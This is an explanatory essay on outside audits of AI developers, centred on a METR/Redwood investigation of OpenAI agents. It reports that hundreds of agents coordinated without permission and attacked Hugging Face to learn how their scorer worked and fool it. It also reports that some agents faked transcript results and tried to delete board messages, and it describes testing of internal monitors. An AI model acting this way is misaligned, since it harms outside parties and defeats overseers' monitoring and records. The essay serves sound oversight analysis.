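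The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has sections on how to select external reviewers, what access they get and what their reviews should contain. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, can request an outside review of a risk report. Both *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* point out that the Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report.

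The August report included a review by Claude. thezvi notes that Claude raised a concern that the model's training might have made Anthropic's tests less reliable. But Claude is Anthropic's own product, so its review is not independent evidence.

A METR staff member tested one safeguard by trying to get past the software that monitors Anthropic's internal use of its models, and found several new weaknesses, all less severe than those Anthropic already knew about. This was more demanding than reading a description of the monitoring, but it did not test the report's overall conclusion.

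### What METR's agreement adds

METR's work on these reports was a mixture of several levels of examination.

| What METR did | Level of examination | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Checked the reports' arguments and stated evidence, including redacted passages in the first two reviews | Report review | Cannot reveal errors that leave no trace in the text |
| Read internal reviews, sample test data and evidence behind an earlier ruling | Partial file review | Covered only some of Anthropic's records |
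| Used a checklist, written questions and one interview | More than a report review, less than a full file review | Depended on what staff knew or were willing to investigate |
| Considered the compute estimates and the survey follow-ups | Report review with extra explanation | METR could not verify the estimates and saw only summaries of the follow-ups |
| Measured the models' abilities and noticed cheating | New tests of some claims | Did not directly test for hidden goals |
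| Tried to get past the internal monitors | New tests of one safeguard | Did not cover the whole report |

Some of the benefit of METR's review is already in Anthropic's report. When METR's questions led Anthropic to correct a claim, everyone who read the revised version benefited, even if they had never heard of METR. A reader of that version should not count the correction again as a reason to trust METR's endorsement.

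METR's agreement still adds some evidence, because METR could have found and reported a fatal flaw. Suppose an insurer is 95% confident in a developer's conclusion after reading its report. Suppose also that of every 100 mistaken conclusions that would reach this stage, 40 rest on bad reasoning, 30 on a false statement that staff would correct if asked the right question, and 30 on an error visible only in the training records. A reviewer that catches 70% of the bad reasoning and half of the false statements would reject 43 of the 100 and accept 57. If it also accepts 95% of correct conclusions, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.57 = 1.67, and its agreement would raise the insurer's confidence from 95% to 96.9%.

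If the same reviewer could also search the training records and catch 60% of the errors there, it would accept only 39 of the 100 mistaken conclusions. The ratio would rise to 2.44 and the insurer's confidence to 97.9%. These numbers are invented. METR's real rates are unknown and can't be inferred from three agreements in three reviews, since all three conclusions may have been correct.

The insurer can learn more from METR's detailed verdicts than from its overall agreement. If she is worried about a model that hides its goals, METR's review of Opus 4.6 should make her less confident in Anthropic's claim on that subject than she was after reading the report alone, even though METR agreed with the report's conclusion.

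## The Hugging Face incident: two organisations, one investigation

METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports mainly by reading documents and getting answers to its questions. In the summer of 2026, it got much closer to the underlying evidence at OpenAI, after a serious incident.

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. About 1,200 agents that should have worked alone began exchanging messages, and roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible.

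OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. The same day, METR and Redwood Research published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Three organisations had now published findings, but METR and Redwood had carried out a single investigation together, and nearly all the evidence they used came from OpenAI.

### Six days at OpenAI

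Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR. Ryan Greenblatt is Redwood's chief scientist and took part under a contract with METR. OpenAI did not pay for the work, but it gave the team about $400,000 worth of free access to its models.

On 29 July the team and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they hid what they were doing. OpenAI asked for one of these, on whether the hacking test itself had encouraged the behaviour. It also set the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the records the team read were from 7 July or later.

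The researchers were due to spend two days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI chose which transcripts to give them, first about 80 and then about 200 more. Each transcript records an agent's actions and written reasoning. A full copy of the agents' message board arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, the researchers warned that they could not draw confident conclusions, because they did not know how complete the data were.

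They tested this when OpenAI invited them back on 5 August. They picked 100 messages at random from the board, found that 15 concerned the attack, and searched their transcripts for the agents that wrote those 15. They found only three. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

For a third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI provided almost 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The team could now trace, at least tentatively, 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in its collection. That result is consistent with a true share of about 95% or higher.

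This sampling was probably the best decision the team made. With a random sample from a second set of records, an auditor can show that a client's selection of files is incomplete, rather than just ask whether it is. The third visit also changed the findings, because the researchers learned only then that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts. They would have missed this if they had stopped after the planned two days.

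OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except the broad scope and terms of the work. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private report contained over a hundred. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted. The team also made corrections and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments on drafts.

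The researchers list a good deal that they did not assess:

- whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances
- how training had produced the behaviour, and how to correct it
- the agents' earlier misconduct during training, and their break-in to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July
- whether the agents used the same board to attack other targets
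- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and how far the security breach extended
- how well OpenAI had investigated the incident, and whether its planned remedies would work
- whether the claims in OpenAI's report, or in its earlier conference presentation, were true

The investigation is not an endorsement of OpenAI's report, because the team had not seen that report before both came out.

### Counting the investigations

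Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that "two independent testing organizations" released their own analysis, then names the three researchers. A photo caption in Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, credits technical reports to OpenAI and "two independent research firms". A hurried reader could easily think two teams had separately reached the same result, though neither phrase is exactly false.

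METR and Redwood each published the full report by Wijk and colleagues, and a day later Redwood posted a summary by Greenblatt (2026) under the same title. Someone searching for confirmation of a claim might find it on all three pages and mistake one investigation for three independent sources.

Suppose a reader thinks a claim about the incident is equally likely to be true or false. Suppose also that one careful investigation supporting the claim would multiply its odds by 5. The investigation should raise her confidence to 83%. If she counts METR and Redwood separately, she will multiply the odds by 5 twice and reach 96%. If she also counts OpenAI as a third independent source, she will reach 99%.

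Redwood's participation could still have made the one investigation more reliable. Greenblatt may have expected different things than his colleagues did and challenged their interpretations, and Redwood put its reputation at risk alongside METR's. A reader might reasonably multiply the odds by 6 instead of 5 for this, but should not multiply them by 25.

OpenAI also writes that it engaged advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. Validation could mean anything from a conversation to a full forensic examination. Until readers know which findings CrowdStrike checked and how, its involvement should add little to their confidence.

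### Where the reports agree, and why

OpenAI's report and the investigation cover many of the same facts. The table compares four of them.

| Question | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models attacked? | Mainly an unreleased research model, with some involvement by GPT-5.6 Sol, a public one | About 95% of the agents used the research model and 5% GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's transcripts |
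| How did the agents first get Hugging Face credentials? | On 10 July an agent found 14 that were publicly exposed and shared them | That morning an agent found working ones exposed online and posted them | OpenAI's transcripts and its copy of the message board |
| When did the attack end? | 13 July | 13 July | OpenAI's records and, separately, Hugging Face's |
| Why did the agents attack? | To find solutions to their tasks | Mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked | OpenAI's transcripts and its copy of the message board |

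On the first two questions, the investigators' agreement mainly shows that OpenAI had read its records correctly. That is useful, because a company could misread its logs or describe them selectively. But if OpenAI had labelled some transcripts with the wrong model's name, both reports would repeat the mistake. The team also could not question the research model, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident.

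The end date has better support. Hugging Face reported that it cut off the attackers' access on 13 July, and the transcripts show the agents losing access at that time. Hugging Face kept its own records, so a gap in OpenAI's logs would not have affected them.

Hugging Face's records are even more important for the basic claim that OpenAI's agents were the attackers. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. OpenAI adds that Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. Such specific matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence. The published details come from OpenAI, but Hugging Face was free to contradict them and had an obvious reason to do so if they were wrong.

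Hugging Face published its own analysis in July. It counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Forlini notes that Hugging Face included lines of code and evidence from its systems, while OpenAI's report is almost all text. Hugging Face's analysis is the best starting point for a reader who wants a second source on what the agents did to the company.

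A reader could also wrongly assume that the investigators had checked one of OpenAI's figures. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from this group. Wijk and colleagues agree that impossible tasks drove agents to cheat, and they cite an estimate by the test's creators that perhaps 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way. Their report supports OpenAI's general explanation, but they never checked the 93% figure.

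### A disagreement about motive

OpenAI writes in its technical report that the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions online, and gives the attack on Hugging Face as an example. Fortune (2026) had already reported something similar in July, describing the models as looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets.

Wijk and colleagues read the records differently. Within hours of starting the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got the answer, and they attacked Hugging Face days later mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Axios reports that Cotra compared the agents to students who steal an answer key and then look for the surveillance footage.

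The disagreement about the motive is some of the best evidence that the investigation was worth having, because it shows that the team did not just repeat OpenAI's conclusions. The team used OpenAI's data, talked to nine of its researchers and sent the company every draft, but still published a different explanation.

The investigators are probably right, since agents that can already produce every answer have little reason to steal them. But some may have wanted solutions as well, and the team found agents that gave this as a reason. Hugging Face's records can't easily settle the question, because an agent would download much the same files for either purpose.

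OpenAI's shorter post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), gives both explanations. It calls looking up solutions a primary driver of the incident, but adds that in many cases agents kept attacking because of what they believed about the scorer. The second explanation matches the investigators' view, but OpenAI may have taken it from them rather than reached it by itself. OpenAI had been reading the team's drafts since the beginning of August, and had said in July that the assessment would inform its own report (OpenAI, 2026). If it did take the explanation from the investigators, its agreement does not independently confirm their finding.

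### Falsified transcripts

At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, about 7%, contain results that agents had deliberately faked. In one, a command should have printed REAL and then paused, but it printed SPOOFTEST and finished immediately. All the cases the team found were small, obvious experiments like this one. The fakes seem to have been meant to fool the automatic scorer, and the team found only rare and weak signs that any were meant to fool people.

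An early search for deception did not find the faked results. On the third visit, the researchers had an AI model search every transcript specifically for tampering, then followed up on what it flagged. This search missed at least one agent that they knew had faked a result, so they believe the true share is somewhat higher than 7%. They also looked for subtler or more extensive falsification and found none.

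They argue that successfully erasing all traces would have been far more advanced than these crude tests, and that they would expect to have seen some attempts in between. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the agents improved gradually and that the intermediate attempts stayed visible.

The team could also compare messages on the board with their authors' transcripts, and most of the sampled messages appeared in both. But this check would not detect an agent that faked a result without posting anything. The board might also have been altered before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because agents had by then gained extensive control of the system that held it. The team saw agents try to delete messages and saw none succeed, but could not rule out that some had.

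OpenAI's report is hard to reconcile with these findings. The company states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see, yet the investigators found faked results in transcripts that OpenAI had given them. Perhaps OpenAI's monitors use a different record, or perhaps OpenAI meant that no agent had managed to alter the record of its earlier actions. The investigators could not comment because they had not seen that sentence. OpenAI could clear this up by explaining which logs it meant.

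At Parmalat, a forged letter misled the auditors who relied on it. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI and the investigators worked from the same transcripts, so a convincing fake transcript would mislead both, though it would not change what Hugging Face's servers had recorded.

### An analyst that might have taken part

Most of the transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so the team gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote well over a thousand pages. Other copies of the same model had made up about 5% of the attackers.

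The researchers checked its work by reading many messages and parts of many transcripts themselves, including some chosen at random. They also adjusted their instructions and sometimes asked a second copy to review what the first had written. They found serious mistakes. One copy left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. OpenAI found a mistake too. It searched the transcripts more thoroughly for whoever wrote the 15 messages about the attack and found six of the writers, while the team's search had found three.

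Bias was harder to correct than carelessness. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-looking description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second copy of the model reviewed the case and suggested that the first copy's summary may have made the case sound too worrying, because other agents had approved the plan. Asking the same model again is a weak check when both copies may share a bias, as the research on correlated errors would predict.

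The team had no real test for deliberate deception by its analyst. The researchers noticed no lies but were not confident they would have caught one, and Cotra told Axios the same. Greenblatt semi-jokingly called the project a "slop-vestigation".

They could have hidden 50 invented transcripts containing known misconduct among the real ones. If GPT-5.6 Sol had reported only 40, readers would know that it missed about a fifth of such cases, whether through error or dishonesty. The invented transcripts would have to be convincing, because a model that recognised them could report those honestly and still lie about the others.

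The two source problems also make each other worse, because the team relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to find the falsified transcripts. If the model missed half of them, the true share would be about 15%.

Some findings depend on the model much less than others. A person can read a message on the board, and Hugging Face can confirm when the attack stopped. The claim that agents rarely tried to deceive people is more doubtful because it depends on a model whose analysis tended to reflect the agents' point of view. OpenAI also reports little evidence of such attempts, but its agreement adds little because it was studying the same agents' records and had probably used its own models to search them.

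### How independent was it?

Critics argued that OpenAI's terms prevented real independence. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed the questions, supplied the data and the model used to read them, and could remove text before publication. It also decides whether the same researchers may come back after the next incident. Some critics wanted access more like that of official accident investigators, who do not need to stay on good terms with an airline. Others thought the researchers should have refused to take part.

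The investigators addressed some of this in their report. They write that METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that they worried about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders. These concerns influenced their judgement calls while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They still stand by their substantive conclusions, and they praise OpenAI for answering questions openly and sharing more data than it first planned.

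Given this admission, the report's tone is probably kinder to OpenAI than it would have been under other terms, but the terms are less likely to have distorted the main facts. If the researchers had refused, the public would have had only OpenAI's explanation of the motive and its assurance about the logs.

The limits on scope seem more serious than the redactions, because they excluded some questions entirely. According to OpenAI's report, staff traced suspicious activity to a run of the same hacking test on 27 June, eleven days before the events that led to the attack, and advised that there was no need to stop it. The investigation did not examine why, because OpenAI's response was out of scope. There is no sign that OpenAI chose the limits to hide this, since it disclosed the episode itself. Still, no second auditor has published an examination of that decision.

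METR had asked for much more in a proposal it published the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. Under that proposal, as The Decoder describes it, AI companies would track incidents in which agents act against people's intentions and investigate the worst in depth. Independent researchers would lead those investigations or at least review them thoroughly. METR had already documented 44 such incidents at several companies.

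| What METR wants investigators to have | What the team had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Use of every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind most of the attack |
| Complete transcripts | Nearly complete ones for agents on the main message board, mostly from 7 to 13 July |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, as the origins of the behaviour were out of scope |
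| Experiments that remove parts of the training data | None, for the same reason |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

METR accepts that a quicker, narrower investigation can help establish basic facts, and the August investigation did that well. METR's proposal would also require a developer to reveal far more about how it trains its models, which OpenAI might resist even if it had nothing to hide. OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to admit METR and other groups as assessors, but those agreements cover other work.

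The most important question for preventing another attack is what caused this one. OpenAI says that training sometimes rewarded agents for cheating, probing their surroundings and contacting one another without permission. This explanation is plausible, and OpenAI supports it with charts from its training runs, but the investigators were not allowed to test it. With the access METR proposed, they could train a similar model without the tasks that rewarded this behaviour, give it the same impossible problems, and see whether it still looked for other agents.

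## What AI audit laws and agreements say about relying on another auditor

OpenAI set many of the terms on which METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack. A law or an industry agreement could set such terms in advance for every audit. It could also bar a second auditor from endorsing work it has not examined, or at least require it to disclose that it hasn't. Whether current laws and agreements do this depends on their rules on who must see the underlying work, whether an auditor may rely on another's findings and must disclose doing so, who pays, and what the public can read.

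### Illinois

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). From 1 January 2028 they must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year. Comparable laws in California and New York, and parts of the EU's AI Act, generally require developers to assess and disclose their own risks, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

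The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act and assesses the developer's internal controls for compliance. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains each deviation and recommends improvements.

The auditor, like a certifier of management systems, could find that the developer in the hacking example had followed its own rules even though the testing firm's script had miscounted the results. The auditor would notice the error only if it checked the testing firm's files. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) mentions access requirements for the audits, but neither it nor the law firms' summaries describe a duty to examine an outside tester's records.

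The Act requires the auditor to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", so whether it may rely on the testing firm depends on what those are. Accountants' standards conflict on this point. The international standards make a group auditor responsible for other firms' work, while the American ones also allow it to divide responsibility and disclose the split. An Illinois auditor that followed the international approach would have to evaluate the testing firm's work before using it, while one that followed the American approach could name the firm and leave it responsible for the hacking result. The law firms' summaries do not describe a rule for choosing between the two.

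Critics doubt that suitable standards and auditors exist. The technology trade group NetChoice objected that the bill created "an impossible compliance obligation" because the auditing profession could not meet it by 2028. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, writes that few outside organisations can assess these models rigorously and securely. Both groups have an interest in lighter regulation, but they may well be right about the shortage. If they are, auditors will probably rely on one another more. For example, an accounting firm that understands internal controls but can't test a model for hacking ability will have to use someone else's results.

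The developer hires the auditor, so it will presumably pay for the audit. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that neither is allowed to have a financial interest in the other. That should prevent either from owning shares in the other, but an auditor that wants next year's contract still has a reason to avoid upsetting the developer.

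The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report, with a summary, within 30 days of receiving the report, according to Levi and colleagues. Crowell & Moring mention only a "high-level summary". A short summary might not show which findings the auditor had checked itself. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). These fines could apply to a developer that skipped its audit, but the law firms describe no penalty for an auditor that signs a report without checking its findings.

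### California and New York

California's bill AB 1405 would regulate the auditors instead of the developers. According to a 2025 California Legislature committee analysis, auditors would enrol with the state and list the kinds of AI system they audit and any accreditation they hold. They would also describe their procedures in enough detail for an outsider to judge whether their audits follow accepted practice. Like accreditation, this would give a reader information about the auditor but not about any particular audit.

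The bill's rule on records would be more useful to a second auditor. It would require the first auditor to keep the documents needed to show the basis of its result, so they would still exist for a later file review. But the bill would not necessarily give the second auditor a right to see them.

AB 1405 also forbids an auditor to knowingly make a material misrepresentation in an audit report. An auditor would break this rule if it claimed to have run 50 tests when it had copied another firm's results, but probably not if it wrote "we agree with the firm's conclusion" without reading the firm's report, because that statement would be true.

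A bill in the New York State Senate would require large developers to engage a "third party verifier" every year. The verifier could not be an affiliate of the developer, but the developer would choose it. It would report on whether the developer had followed its own safety framework, so it would have the same limitation as the Illinois auditor.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

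The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four layers of checking that each company promised:

- controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that also assesses whether they work
- a board committee that receives reports from all of these people

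The second and third layers cover the same question about the same controls. If the outside auditor accepts the internal team's tests, the board committee will read two favourable reports based on one set of tests. Accounting standards require outside auditors to repeat some of an internal auditor's work, but the quoted terms of the Accord contain no such rule. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord also does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. The companies are to work out standards among themselves.

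The table compares the three most developed texts. "None described" means that the source used for that text describes none. The sources are law firms' summaries of the Illinois Act, the committee analysis of AB 1405 and the quoted terms of the Accord.

| Question | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must see the underlying work? | Some access requirements, but no described duty to open an outside tester's files | None described, though auditors must keep records | None described |
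| May an auditor rely on another's findings? | Depends on which auditing standards apply | None described | None described |
| Must it disclose this? | Depends on which auditing standards apply | Only a ban on knowing misrepresentation | None described |
| Who pays? | Presumably the developer, which hires the auditor | None described | None described |
| What does the public get? | A summary and, by one account, a redacted report | None described | None described; reports go to the board |

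### The AI Assurance Levels

A standard label for an audit's depth could fill some of these gaps. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which show how much an auditor had to rely on the developer's word.

At the lower levels, auditors depend more on what the company tells them and can mainly judge a particular system. AAL-1 represents the best of current practice, and Brundage and colleagues propose it as the starting point for all frontier AI. AAL-2 requires auditors to have more access to non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and look more broadly at risks across the organisation. Brundage and colleagues want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon.

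Nobody can yet carry out an AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit, for technical and organisational reasons. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. Parmalat's auditors, who accepted a forged bank letter, would have needed a similar level of assurance.

Auditors would get more access at higher levels of assurance. Depending on the level and the audit's scope, they might examine a model's internal workings, training processes and governance records, and interview staff. Because developers change their models often, the proposal combines occasional deep assessments with continuous monitoring and extra reviews after major releases or incidents. Each finding would come with a list of the assumptions it depends on and would automatically lapse when one of them stopped being true.

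The scheme is much better suited to grading the first auditor's work than a second auditor's statement about it. Suppose the testing firm completes an AAL-2 audit, and the institute reads the report and agrees. The institute has not examined the developer, so its work would not qualify for any level. But an insurer who read "AAL-2 audit, endorsed by a leading institute" could easily think that both organisations had worked at AAL-2. The institute could avoid this by labelling its examination separately and listing the findings it accepted on the firm's word. Its endorsement should also lapse when the firm's findings lapse.

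The proposal would also help by having companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for independent, public analysis of audit quality, which could include file reviews of particular audits. Auditors without enough expertise could subcontract work or form consortia. The lead auditor would then have to decide how closely to check its partners, as group auditors have long had to do.

Several of the proposal's many co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already assess AI companies and would probably get more work if audits became standard. That is a reason to examine the case for audits carefully, though people who do this work are also likely to know what a good audit requires.

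### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro, OpenAI described the agreements as part of its commitments under the Accord. The terms below come from the announcements that thezvi quotes and describes.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against it, and whether its safeguards would notice | Two reports, after redaction of confidential information |
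| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and possibly its monitoring systems later | No terms quoted |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests of how trained models behave | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

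Apollo's terms bar it from publishing information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

The rule should help readers distinguish what Apollo verified from what OpenAI vouched for. It also gives OpenAI a way to keep awkward information out of the report. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week, and no accessible record shows it, OpenAI could decline to attest to it. The public would learn that Apollo's conclusion was limited, but not that the monitor had been off.

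The four assessors will mostly examine different questions. Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert OpenAI's control, that strong tests do not provoke them to try, that they have not tried during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt. METR's work on the training run overlaps with the first claim, and its possible second assessment overlaps with the fourth. Transluce will examine some of the tests relevant to the second claim. Goodfire will debug models for OpenAI, which thezvi thinks looks a lot like contract work.

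Suppose OpenAI's models are safe only if four claims are all true, and four assessors each check a different claim and leave an insurer 95% confident in it. If the claims are independent, the insurer should be only about 81% confident (0.95⁴) that all four are true. If she started at even odds and mistook the reports for four independent checks of a single claim, she would multiply her odds by 19 four times and reach about 130,000 to 1.

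The overlaps could still provide some checks. METR might find deceptive behaviour in the training run that did not appear in Apollo's samples. Transluce might show that OpenAI's tests were too easy, which would weaken any conclusion Apollo had drawn from a good result on them. To make full use of the overlaps, the assessors would need to examine some of the same material separately and then compare their findings. Even then, a gap in OpenAI's records would mislead them all.

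None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies, which thezvi considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. From 2028, an Illinois auditor would check something close to this, but might not test any models. A hospital manager who wants to know whether OpenAI's tests are sound and whether it acts on the results would need both kinds of work.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI's influence over the assessments. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for security, technical or commercial reasons, and chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. Transluce may use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approved in advance. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's scope is narrower than METR proposed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators employee-like access in September,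 and critics argue that these terms fall well short of that.

OpenAI defends the rules by saying that it developed them with input from the assessors and that the rules balance deep access against security, confidentiality and independence. It also calls these agreements a first phase. Transluce expects to return for about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access and information about how test results affect decisions to release a model. That visit would come closer to testing whether OpenAI takes its own evidence seriously.

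### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

METR got much more access at Anthropic. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on similar risks.

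METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. When METR reviewed the report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. The new terms seem close to AAL-2, because they let METR examine the organisation and rely less on prepared answers. OpenAI's four narrower assessments seem closer to AAL-1.

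Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, and most will have less freedom than METR, which is so far the only one in the highest tier. Evaluators in the middle tier may publish without approval but have less access than METR. Those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It is therefore a second auditor of Anthropic's self-assessment, but Anthropic can stop it from publishing its findings.

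An example shows how much a veto can matter. The invented reviewer of risk reports accepted 57% of mistaken conclusions, and its agreement raised an insurer's confidence from 95% to 96.9%. But suppose the developer secretly hires three such reviewers, whose errors are independent, and publishes one favourable review if it gets any. The chance that at least one of them accepts a mistaken conclusion is

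1 − 0.43³ ≈ 92%

The published review would then raise the insurer's confidence only to 95.4%. There is no sign that Anthropic does this, and it has announced that SecureBio is reviewing the chapter.

Brundage and colleagues also worry that companies will shop for favourable auditors, and want standard terms of engagement to prevent it. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, as NDTV notes, so an evaluator known for being harsh may never be invited. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic requires evaluators to have suitable expertise and be independent, for example by not owning its shares or receiving its funding.

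### Money and access

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing payment for its evaluations, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It does accept model access and free use of models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and it also needs these for its research and engineering. OpenAI pays other outside assessors in cash or subsidised computing but never ties payment to the results, according to a summary of an OpenAI post by Stan Ventures, a marketing company.

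Paying the same fee for good and bad results removes one incentive to be lenient, but the assessor may still want to be hired again. METR has a similar problem even without a fee, because a developer can decline to invite it back. An evaluator that works with several companies is under less pressure, since no single one can end its work. It can test public models without permission, as METR did with two from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, but it would not get the training records that way.

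Developers have often used their control of access to limit what evaluators publish. In July 2025 OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it reported outside evaluators' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top of the post. That disclosure was valuable because readers could then consider what the post might have left out.

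That summer METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring system. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages and the public got a broad summary. The evaluators could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they stated that they had not verified this. Their statement is a good model for disclosing reliance, because readers can see that OpenAI's word is the only evidence for the fixes.

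Developers have legitimate secrets, and evaluators who work inside several companies could carry a valuable idea from one to another, even by accident. The restrictions make sense when they cover those secrets, but a developer with the power to approve the whole post could also hide an embarrassing result.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

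Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he added, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." He believed the real reason was that he had warned that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied.

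OpenAI answered that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a serious breach of trust beyond what the researchers' public letter described. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and said that many of its researchers worked productively with outside safety groups. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* quotes the statement at length. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave no more specific reasons.

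The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Both accounts might describe the same events, if the researchers shared something with METR that they considered part of their job and OpenAI considered secret. OpenAI may have good reasons not to discuss former employees, but without details, outsiders can't judge whether the rule was clear or the punishment fair.

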